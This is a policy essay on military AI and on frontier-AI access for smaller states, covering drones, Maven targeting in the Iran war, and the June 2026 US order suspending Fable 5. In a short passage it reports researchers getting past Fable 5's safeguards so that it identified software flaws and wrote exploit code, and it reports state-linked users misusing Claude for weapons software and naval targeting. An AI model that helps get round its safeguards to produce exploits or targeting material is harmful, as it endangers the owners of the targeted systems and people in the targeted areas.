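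In one well-documented case from June 2025, Ukrainian air defences brought down a Russian drone that looked like an ordinary Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone. Recorded Future (2026), a company that analyses security threats, reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found a thermal camera inside, connected to a Jetson Orin, a small AI computer from the American company Nvidia. Together they allowed the drone to identify a target and guide itself to it without GPS. Russia, the neighbour Ukraine fears most, has a huge nuclear arsenal but no frontier AI developer.

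Ukraine builds such systems too. The company TENCORE makes AI KIT, a module that lets an unmanned ground vehicle navigate by itself. The Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi reported in *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) that the module was moving towards mass production in November. The savings figure in the title comes from combat units' own statistics. Ukraine's Achilles brigade then tested AI KIT on a combat mission, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). A vehicle that drives itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person still decides what it attacks, but navigation is one of the harder parts of building such a weapon.

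Some of these weapons are much older than today's frontier models. In the 1990s Israel was already exporting the Harpy, a drone that searches for radar transmitters and dives into them. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator, though the panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode. Chatham House expects more countries to produce AI with both civilian and military uses, and points to growing industries in Israel, Ukraine, South Korea, Britain and the European Union.

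Iran says that its Shahed-161 and Arash-2 drones use AI, but nobody outside Iran has confirmed this. Recorded Future found no public examination that identified AI components in Iranian drones downed between 28 February and 1 June 2026. In its view, Iran's main successes came from older methods, such as overwhelming air defences with large numbers of cheap drones and missiles. A neighbour can therefore do serious damage with little or no AI.

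Limits on entry mostly don't cover onboard chips. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is appealing partly because it would cover so few chips. Extending it to the small modules in drones would mean policing parts that also go into farm robots and security cameras. Stricter rules would also be hard to enforce. Despite years of Western export controls, American companies made more than three-quarters of the components in the onboard computer of Russia's Geran-4 strike drone, according to Militarnyi's *Geran-4's On-Board Computer* (2026). Most of these are probably ordinary electronic parts, which are even harder to track than AI chips.

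Frontier developers affect these weapons indirectly, because their models can help engineers write the software. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that people in China, Russia and Yemen used Claude to develop software for missiles, armed drones and targeting systems, or to support intelligence gathering and procurement for weapons programmes. Limiting access could slow this work. However, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that, except for one case of distillation, the misuse it found involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Keeping the more powerful Fable and Mythos models from these users would therefore have changed little.

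The same report describes a theft that bypassed such limits, because a state that can steal a finished vision system does not need to train one. A hacking group linked to Russian espionage stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. The group also copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components.

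Limits could matter more for future weapons. If computing needs keep falling as Toner describes, some of today's frontier abilities will eventually run on a drone. Slowing the frontier would delay that. Only a cap on development would slow the leaders, and even a cap would not change existing drones.

### Large models in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources on one map.

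Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the planning process that Maven speeds up. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. A specialist matches targets to available munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the results into a war plan, which other officers use to write orders for individual units. Maven helps to generate targets, match them with weapons and assess the damage afterwards. American policy still requires a person to select each target.

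Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language abilities, but accounts of its importance differ. The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Responsible Statecraft calls Claude central to Maven and says the Pentagon would keep it until it had a replacement, despite having banned Anthropic's products. Defense One considers Claude an add-on, because Maven's damage assessment and data fusion existed before any large language model. It says Claude mainly helps the other parts work together and gives officers a simpler way to use them. These accounts are partly compatible, because the Post describes the whole system and Claude is one component.

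Judging by the available numbers, older AI also appears to account for most of the gain. According to CSIS, about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Palantir announced its partnership to bring Claude to classified networks only in November 2024. An anonymous American official quoted by CSIS said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, these would make targeting 50 times faster, but CSIS puts the number of targets struck on the first day at only ten times what was possible before Maven. The official may have exaggerated, or aircraft and munitions may have become the main constraint.

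Other frontier models may have played a part. In June a senior Pentagon official said that American forces had used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, in strikes on Iran, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). The official's statement does not establish what Grok did.

Greater speed made one of the worst errors of the war harder to catch. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Defense One gave the death toll as 175 in March, and O'Connor gave it as 156, including 120 children, in November. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. A fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, but American intelligence had apparently missed the change. A person using an old map could have made the same mistake, but Defense One argues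 that Maven produced targets faster than staff could check the data behind them.

The campaign also did not bring a decisive victory. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. That is a reasonable reading, but it offers little comfort to a small country, because the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader and many states could not absorb 13,000 strikes and go on fighting.

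A neighbour that wanted a system like Maven would need much more than a language model. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East fed Maven data from 179 sources, and it had the aircraft and missiles to act on the results. An open model a few months behind the frontier could probably do much of the language work, such as summarising reports and comparing options. Satellites, secure networks and trained staff would be harder to obtain, so a limit on frontier models would deny most regional powers one of the easier parts to replace.

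Iran's side used frontier AI on a smaller scale. Anthropic found that an Iran-linked account had used Claude to track American naval forces, prepare targeting material and research weaknesses in ships' systems (Schuler, *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, 2026). The user drew on public information, including names of personnel in photo captions and identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast (Prokerala, *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases*, 2026). Anthropic could not tell whether Iran used the material in any operation.

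This case somewhat supports limits on access. Anthropic noticed and disrupted the activity because Claude ran on computers the company could monitor. If the user had downloaded an open model, no developer would have seen the activity. A small state would get the same benefit only if foreign developers also looked for threats to its forces and warned it in time.

### When a holder supplies the neighbour

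A state can gain an advantage over its neighbour without building frontier AI, by buying or borrowing it. Article I of the NPT addresses this problem for nuclear weapons by banning nuclear powers from transferring them "to any recipient whatsoever", including allies. A small state therefore doesn't have to wonder whether the United States will give nuclear weapons to its neighbour.

The AI proposals described earlier are more permissive. Both Belfield's agreement and the measures of Hendrycks and colleagues would allow a government in good standing to obtain frontier AI for its armed forces. These rules screen buyers for carelessness or extremism, but a government that passes both tests may still be hostile to its neighbours.

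The United States shares military AI with friendly states. NATO allies use Maven, and one of its tools speeds up decisions about which intelligence to release to partner countries. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes Palantir's work with Ukraine's armed forces and the role there of Perennial Autonomy, the drone company of former Google head Eric Schmidt. Schmidt also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Helping Ukraine is consistent with that strategy, which aims to keep AI from rogue actors, because Ukraine is not one. But it shows how the proposal differs from the NPT, which bars nuclear powers from giving nuclear weapons even to friendly states.

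A strict equivalent of Article I would have a serious drawback, because it would have denied Ukraine some of the help it received against a much larger invader. A small state's choice of rule should depend on whether it expects to be the side that receives help.

The earlier formula for the chance of a successful attack, p = 0.10 + 0.005 × (A − D), can show this with invented numbers. Suppose that a limit keeps two rival states at level 60, and that a holder's AI would raise either to 80. Let q be the chance that the holder supplies only the rival, and r the chance that it supplies only the state itself. On average,

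p = 0.10 + 0.10 × (q − r)

If r is 0.5 and q is 0.1, both states face a risk of 0.10 when the holder supplies neither. When it supplies only the favoured state, that state's risk falls to 0.06 and its rival's rises to 0.14, because the two chances are reversed for the rival. The limit combined with selective supply therefore shifts risk from the favoured state to its rival and leaves the total unchanged.

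A promise by the United States and China would not cover all suppliers either. In 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of Turkish armed drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. Neither Turkey nor Israel had a frontier developer. Russia also uses Iranian drone designs and has reportedly sent Iran parts that improve the drones' navigation and targeting.

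### India and Pakistan

In May 2025 India attacked targets in Pakistan in Operation Sindoor, and several days of fighting followed. Nishtha Gupta writes in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (2026) that the conflict demonstrated India's AI-assisted targeting. She does not measure how much AI contributed, so Sindoor does not show that the side with better AI won because of it.

India's access to foreign AI is much better documented. Gupta reports that 90 per cent of India's AI computing runs on American servers, and that the state's AI programme has installed more than 38,000 AI chips, all of them foreign. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that coordinates policy on areas from minerals and chip factories to frontier AI. Some Indian organisations have also had access to Claude Mythos Preview.

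A limit that stopped India from building frontier AI would do little to reassure Pakistan, because India is not a frontier developer now and its armed forces could benefit from American models if Washington allowed it. Pakistan would most likely turn to China, its main arms supplier. Two AI suppliers might reproduce South Asia's existing alliances, and each side would have to judge how much access the other's supplier was likely to give.

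India is also less secure than it looks to Pakistan. When India bought French Rafale fighters, France kept the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment. Gupta says India therefore needs French permission for any substantial change, including fitting its own weapons. An AI supplier could keep similar control over a model, and could withdraw a hosted model during a war.

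### Iran and the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates has far better access to frontier AI than Iran does. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build very large AI data centres. According to Chatham House, the country used its capital and energy to obtain advanced models and investment in return for relying on American technology.

The Emirates' advantage in access to frontier AI did not settle their contest with Iran in 2026, and hosting the infrastructure for it gave Iran something new to attack. Emirati air defences were strong and had stopped hundreds of Iranian drones by 3 March, but other drones hit Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Later that month Iran named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, as legitimate military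 targets.

The equipment the defenders wanted most urgently came from Ukraine, a state without frontier AI. Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, reports that the United States and its allies asked Ukraine for help after using up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days. At $1,000 each, a thousand interceptors would cost $1 million, although some would miss. For a Gulf state facing many cheap drones, a supply of cheap interceptors was probably worth more than another improvement in its language models.

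This is only one conflict, and it was mainly between Iran and two much stronger opponents. The Emirates might have suffered more without American intelligence, some of which AI had helped to process. Still, Iran hit several of its neighbours without having a frontier developer, which counts against the idea that a state is safe if its neighbour has no frontier AI.

### Suppliers as a restraint

Defenders of limits can reasonably reply that if only two countries can supply the best AI, those countries can attach conditions to its use and cut off a client that attacks its neighbour. A government worried about such an attack would also have only two suppliers to persuade. With 20 suppliers, an aggressive state could nearly always find one willing to sell without conditions.

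The nuclear record gives this some support, because Nye credits American conditions with restraining South Korea and Taiwan. AI suppliers may have even more direct control, since a company can switch off a hosted model from abroad. The customer may then struggle to replace it quickly. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that relying on a single AI supplier had made it hard to turn on other models quickly, because connecting them to classified networks took so much work. A small country would find the change even harder.

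The number of suppliers matters a great deal in a simple calculation. Suppose that each supplier, deciding independently, has a 30 per cent chance of being willing to arm an aggressive state. These are the chances that the state finds at least one:

With two suppliers: 1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent

With 20 suppliers: 1 − 0.7²⁰ = 99.9 per cent

With two suppliers instead of 20, the aggressor succeeds much less often, but still about half the time. Its chance falls below 10 per cent only if each supplier is willing to supply it no more than about 5 per cent of the time. Rival suppliers also do not decide independently. If Washington refuses a client, Beijing may see a chance to win an ally, and vice versa.

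A supplier may also restrain the country that is defending itself. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore, because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink satellite service there. Musk may have sincerely feared escalation, but Ukraine had no way to overrule him.

Companies need their governments' tolerance to set their own limits. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk and reached agreements with other frontier developers. If a company cannot hold its own government to such terms, a foreign state has little reason to expect protection from them.

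To protect client states, Gupta proposes that contracts forbid AI suppliers from withdrawing service during a conflict. The rule would be valuable to a country under attack, but it would also protect an aggressor from losing its AI during an invasion. The attacked neighbour would want the opposite rule, and a workable contract would have to say who decides which side is the aggressor. Gupta points out that no international agreement covers even the simpler case of two warring states that use the same cloud company.

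This control does not extend to a model already on board a drone. A vision system on a Jetson module works without an internet connection, so its maker can refuse updates and spare parts but cannot turn it off. Suppliers can restrain the planning of a long campaign much better than they can stop a drone attack next week. Their influence may shrink further if Chatham House is right that military AI industries will grow in more countries. That would give clients a wider choice of suppliers and leave their neighbours with fewer places to appeal.

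### Rules on the weapons themselves

Governments could instead regulate autonomous weapons directly, whatever models or chips the weapons contain. On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The work should take two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said it should establish which weapons international humanitarian law already forbids and which states may use under regulation.

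The parties did not settle whether the result will be binding. Every decision needs consensus, and some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the text says "elaborate". A majority entered the talks in favour of a binding agreement, and halfway through the conference the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing. It is still more than other forums have achieved lately. At a summit in Spain in February, only 35 countries, not including the United States or China, endorsed a voluntary declaration on military AI, compared with roughly 60 at each of the two earlier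 summits.

For a state worried about its neighbours, a weapons rule has clear advantages over a limit on developers. It would apply to a small vision model as well as a large one, and to drones from Turkey or Iran as well as from the holder states. It could bind the holders too, so H, the harm a small state expects from them, might fall. Farmers, hospitals and software companies could use AI as before.

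The state would still give up cheap autonomous drones, which can help a small country hold off a larger one. Ukraine would be reluctant to lose them while Russia kept its own. A treaty could reduce this loss by allowing weapons that only attack incoming drones or missiles. Thoni's distinction between forbidden and regulated weapons would allow this.

Systems like Maven might also fall outside the rule. If the treaty covers only weapons that select their own targets, an army can comply by having an officer approve each target on a screen, even if the officer has only seconds to do so. The Minab strike followed a process in which people were formally responsible for choosing targets. Stop Killer Robots lists AI in the targeting cycle among its concerns, but the holders will probably resist any limit on a system they consider so useful.

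Checking compliance would be difficult, because a software update can turn a remotely controlled drone into one that picks its own targets, so inspectors could not rely on counting drones. Wreckage can provide evidence afterwards, as it did when Ukrainian specialists found the Jetson module in the Shahed. Such a module is evidence of what a drone could do, but it might not show whether an operator was in control at the time.

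Supporters of a binding treaty could leave the consensus forum and sign one among themselves, as states did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. A small country could benefit even if the United States, Russia and China stayed out, provided that the neighbours it feared also signed. If those neighbours stay out, members may withdraw. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never signed.

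## Dependence on the states that hold frontier AI

If only two countries can supply the best AI, an aggressive state has fewer places to buy it, but so does every other customer. The two governments can refuse a bank, a hospital or an ally's cyber agency as well as an aggressor. This power adds to H, the harm a state can expect from the holders. The United States used the power in June 2026, when it barred all foreigners from the two newest models of one American company.

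### How dependence becomes leverage

A supplier's government gains leverage over a foreign customer when the customer relies on the product for something essential and can't replace it in time, and the government has the legal power to stop the supply and is willing to use it. If any of these four conditions is missing, a threat to cut off supply is much weaker. For example, nobody could coerce a country by withholding films, even if it got all of them from Hollywood, because films aren't essential.

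The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out a theory of such power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks for money and data grew around a few hubs because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A government with jurisdiction over a hub can cut off its opponents (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"), provided it also has laws and agencies that let it act. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system through which banks send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

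Hosted AI models are unusually easy to cut off because the weights never leave the developer's country. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology. A state keeps the chips it bought before an export ban and can go on running open weights it has downloaded, but it loses a rented model when the developer switches it off.

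The panopticon effect could apply too. With its Fable 5 model, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. A ministry that uses a hosted model to search its own tax system for flaws leaves a record of those flaws on computers under American jurisdiction. Anthropic's policy is a reasonable security measure and is not evidence that the US government reads foreign customers' requests.

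The theory fits AI less well in one respect, which is that a bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a company can use a different AI model from its trading partners. Frontier AI is concentrated mainly because it is expensive to build. Switching models should therefore be easier than leaving SWIFT, if a good alternative exists.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Project Glasswing partners.

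Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department told the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

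Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair it. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit.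 Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, attackers could already get elsewhere anything the order kept from them.

The order also applied far beyond the threat it named. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in a set of listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but covered foreigners of every nationality, so a Canadian hospital came under the same ban as a Russian spy agency.

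On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The approved partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The shutdown had until then affected Americans and foreigners alike, but the exemption restored the model to some American defenders and not to foreign ones.

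The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Organisations abroad waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over its other domestic and international partners.

Most users abroad probably lost little. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few firms would have had time to build anything essential on it, and they could go back to the older Opus 4.8. Foreign cyberdefenders lost more, because they had to wait longer than their American counterparts for the stronger model. India's IT ministry turned to other models instead. The settlement, in which foreign customers had no part, also permanently changed the product. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

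They also had few ways to appeal. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, slightly overstated this when it wrote that a foreign government could withdraw such models "on a whim, without recourse". One customer with employees in Canada did sue on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. The government lifted the order a week later. The outage lasted less than three weeks, which is too short for a lawsuit to be much help.

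The order probably ended partly because it was so blunt. It left American customers as well as foreigners without Fable 5, and a group of cybersecurity leaders organised by Alex Stamos urged the administration to reverse course. Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

A future order might lack this restraint. If developers learn to verify their customers' identities, Washington could cut off foreigners without disrupting Americans' service, so fewer Americans would object. The identity checks that Hendrycks and colleagues want for dangerous abilities would make this easier, even though they are aimed at terrorists. A non-frontier state that supports such checks for its own security should count this as a drawback.

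### Allies, NATO and an unpublished framework

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned. The official agenda hardly touched on AI, but allies were arguing about it in private, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. European governments and EU institutions had been asking for access to Mythos, which American agencies were already testing for cyberdefence and espionage. Stanciuc writes that President Trump arrived with unusual leverage because his government decided which allies could have the most advanced systems.

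Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, told Politico that allies can obtain every capability their adversaries can, if they move first. For the strongest hacking models, allies need American consent to move first. An ally waiting for access also can't easily tell whether the delay is for safety or for bargaining. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from Britain's Royal United Services Institute, describes a related change in which decisions about who may use these models are moving from open politics to the narrower field of national security.

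The legal position doesn't make access more predictable. An executive order of 2 June created a "voluntary framework" for the government to review frontier models for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The ban on Fable and Mythos followed ten days later. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, since a company that has watched a rival lose its newest product is unlikely to treat a request as optional. The think tank opposes the administration on many other issues, but its reading of the incentives is convincing.

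The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The uncertainty about sharing is the most serious for an ally. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September without giving it to Britain's AISI, outsiders couldn't know whether an American rule had played any part.

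It is also doubtful that the Commerce Department had the power it used. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it. The government could reply that access lets a foreign company distil the model and so obtain the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on this argument, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt the finished form of ordinary software, even though a determined engineer can take that apart too. These legal doubts offer little protection to customers abroad, because Anthropic obeyed the order within hours despite disagreeing with it. Even if the department lacked the power, the order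 would have the same effect until somebody overturned or withdrew it.

The Biden administration had tried a more orderly approach to chips with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries were in the middle tier, each capped at roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre companies. This tier included India, Israel, Switzerland and several NATO members, such as Poland and Estonia.

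In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI*, the law firm Gibson Dunn advised companies to start preparing for the AI Diffusion Rule because it expected enough of the rule to survive the change of president. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the new administration announced it was rescinding the rule because it "stifled American innovation". It promised a replacement, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested could be anything from stricter worldwide licensing to separate deals or controls aimed at South-East Asia.

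Middle-tier countries were better off without the caps. But the rule had specified how much they could buy and for how long, and nothing as definite replaced it. This makes planning harder, because a finance ministry can plan around a known cap but not around a letter that arrives without warning.

### Leicht's forecast

Even before the June order, Leicht's *Cut Off* predicted that access would narrow because of security concerns, scarce computing power and the American government's involvement.

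Leicht argues that, to limit misuse, a developer with a model that is good at hacking or biology will give it to defenders first, then to customers it has checked, and to everyone else only when it is no longer the best available. He adds that the risk of theft will make developers hesitate to run their weights in poorly guarded data centres abroad. He thinks distillation is more pressing still, because if rivals can copy a model's abilities within about six months, the developer has only those months to earn back its research costs. He therefore expects stricter identity checks and more conditions based on where a customer comes from.

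His second reason is that every request to a frontier model uses chips that could have served someone else, whereas Microsoft can sell one more licence for ordinary software at almost no cost. He thinks falling prices don't solve this, because by the time this year's best model becomes cheap next year, there will be a better and more expensive one.

When computing power is scarce, foreigners' share depends on how the developer divides it. Suppose a developer can serve 100 units of demand, but Americans want 80 and foreigners want 60. If the developer cuts everyone by the same proportion, foreigners get 60 × 100/140, or about 43 units. If it serves Americans first, foreigners get 20, a third of what they want. Leicht thinks Washington may ask for this second rule, because in 2025 some politicians proposed giving Americans first refusal on American chips. The White House has already cited scarce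 computing power as a reason not to let more organisations use Mythos.

The third reason is that governments can also use controls with a genuine security purpose for other ends. Leicht writes that the Trump administration likes to bundle issues and has used intelligence sharing to break deadlocks over trade. He expects that once the US government controls access to frontier models, some administration will use that control in an unrelated dispute. An intelligence agency may also prefer to delay a model that would reveal software flaws the agency is exploiting.

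The three reasons strengthen each other. A developer short of chips loses little by refusing a risky foreign customer, and a government that wants control can cite that risk as a justification. In a later essay, *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security officials who now worry about open weights to raise the same concerns about paid access and data centres abroad.

Events since then partly support Leicht. The government intervened twice in one month, but Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days and GPT-5.6 had a limited release for 12, so for general-purpose models, narrower access has so far meant a delay of weeks. He expects each model to reach nearly everyone after some months, though often with limits on how much they can use it and how. A marketing firm can tolerate that, but a cyber agency may not be able to, because waiting uses up part of the few months before attackers have an open model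 of similar strength.

### What holds the suppliers back

American developers want foreign customers, but that gave Anthropic no power to resist the order. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, plans to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and a developer known for sudden shutdowns will find such contracts harder to win. Leicht accepts that new markets and the goodwill of foreign governments have value for the companies. Yet the wish for revenue may even have made Anthropic more accommodating. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) notes that open hostility with the administration could hinder the sale.

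Competition between suppliers helps if restrictions affect only one of them. On the night of 12 June, a foreign company could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the US government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other developers' models. Two weeks later, OpenAI was limiting its new model at the government's request. American developers compete for customers but are subject to the same government, so buying from several of them protects a foreign customer against that government's restrictions no better than buying from one.

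Chinese open-weight models are better insurance, because Washington can't switch them off and Beijing can't recall copies already downloaded. They are also good enough to worry American companies. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reported that the ban ended just as a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks. This competition gives Washington a selfish reason to avoid cutting off access. An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, warned that every unpredictable pause in American access risks pushing companies and governments towards Chinese technology.

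Published Chinese models are an imperfect fallback, even apart from their capability lag and the need for chips. Some regulators will not want Chinese software in a power grid or a hospital, whatever it costs. Chinese companies can also stop publishing new models, and the fallback would then become less useful every month.

The quick restoration of access is the most reassuring evidence, because it shows that the administration cared about the harm its controls caused. But the restoration was conditional. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic promised, among other things, to look for and deal with security risks, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Tunisian site Noqta (2026) reports that he reserved the right in his letter to bring them back if "circumstances change". Foreign users regained access through a bargain between an American company and its government. Their own governments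 would be in a weaker position if the US government's next dispute were with them.

### What limits on new developers add

Much of this dependence would exist without any limit on entry. Kenya would not have built a frontier model in either case, and the June order would have reached Kenyan users whether or not American export controls had held back developers in other countries. Compared with a world without the limit, most states lose a choice of suppliers, namely the models that developers in France, Korea, Japan or China might have built and the open weights that some of them might have published.

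A simple calculation separates the cost of dependence from the part of it that a limit causes. Let v be the value that a country gets from a hosted model each month, m the length of a cut-off in months, t the months it takes to switch to a substitute, and f the share of the value that the substitute provides. If the cut-off lasts longer than the switch takes,

cost = v × [t + (m − t) × (1 − f)]

With invented values of v = $10 million, m = 6 and t = 2, a good substitute (f = 0.8) brings the cost to 10 × (2 + 4 × 0.2) = $28 million. If a limit leaves only a poorer substitute (f = 0.5), the cost is 10 × (2 + 4 × 0.5) = $40 million. The limit is responsible for $12 million of that $40 million.

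The limit may also make a cut-off more likely, because a supplier with fewer rivals would lose fewer customers by using its power. If the chance of a cut-off rises from 10 to 20 per cent a year, the expected annual cost nearly triples, from $2.8 million to $8 million. Even without a cut-off, a threat can be enough to win concessions. To avoid a cut-off, the country would have reason to concede up to $40 million in trade or at the UN, up from $28 million before the limit.

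If a cut-off is shorter than t, the country never gets to use the substitute. An 18-day outage costs it about $6 million however good the alternatives are, unless it has already tested a second model and can switch the same day. This cheap preparation protects against an episode like the one in June, but the number of suppliers worldwide matters more in a long dispute.

The design of the limit makes a large difference. Belfield's agreement would let any state that adopts the safeguards keep buying chips, so a careful developer in Seoul or Paris could still compete. Export controls that one government can tighten at will don't guarantee that access. A limit on releasing weights would harm most non-frontier states more than either, because it removes the one substitute that a foreign government can't withdraw.

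South Korea, Japan and the large European countries have the most to lose from a limit on entry. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a Korean government count of notable AI models in 2025: 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Japan's Noetra project has 44 investors and is developing models for robots and industry. The Brookings paper doesn't expect these countries to match the states that hold frontier AI in every area. It recommends that they pool chips, training and public purchasing, mainly for uses such as hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers care who controls the system.

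States without frontier AI may never build their own. Brookings estimates that a serious effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and says that the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so even this project for greater independence depends on American permission. Still, the option to build can be valuable even if no state uses it, because a customer that could build a tolerable alternative can reject bad terms. A limit on entry would take that bargaining position away.

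Washington may get a similar result without a treaty. Pax Silica, the coalition that India joined in February, had 24 signatories by September, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, that would bar members from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The immediate target was a rival Chinese organisation with 29 founding members, but the wording could also cover a joint project between Europe, Japan and South Korea. Nobody has confirmed that the State Department sent the letter.

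These countries have leverage, since American AI relies on Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory chips. Brookings advises against using them to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation the middle powers want to avoid. The Lowy Institute, by contrast, wants Australia to use its minerals and energy to gain a share in the AI industry. Brookings is probably right about open threats, at least for goods like minerals whose loss is felt slowly, because an ore shortage takes months to hurt a chipmaker, while access to a hosted model can be cut off the same day.

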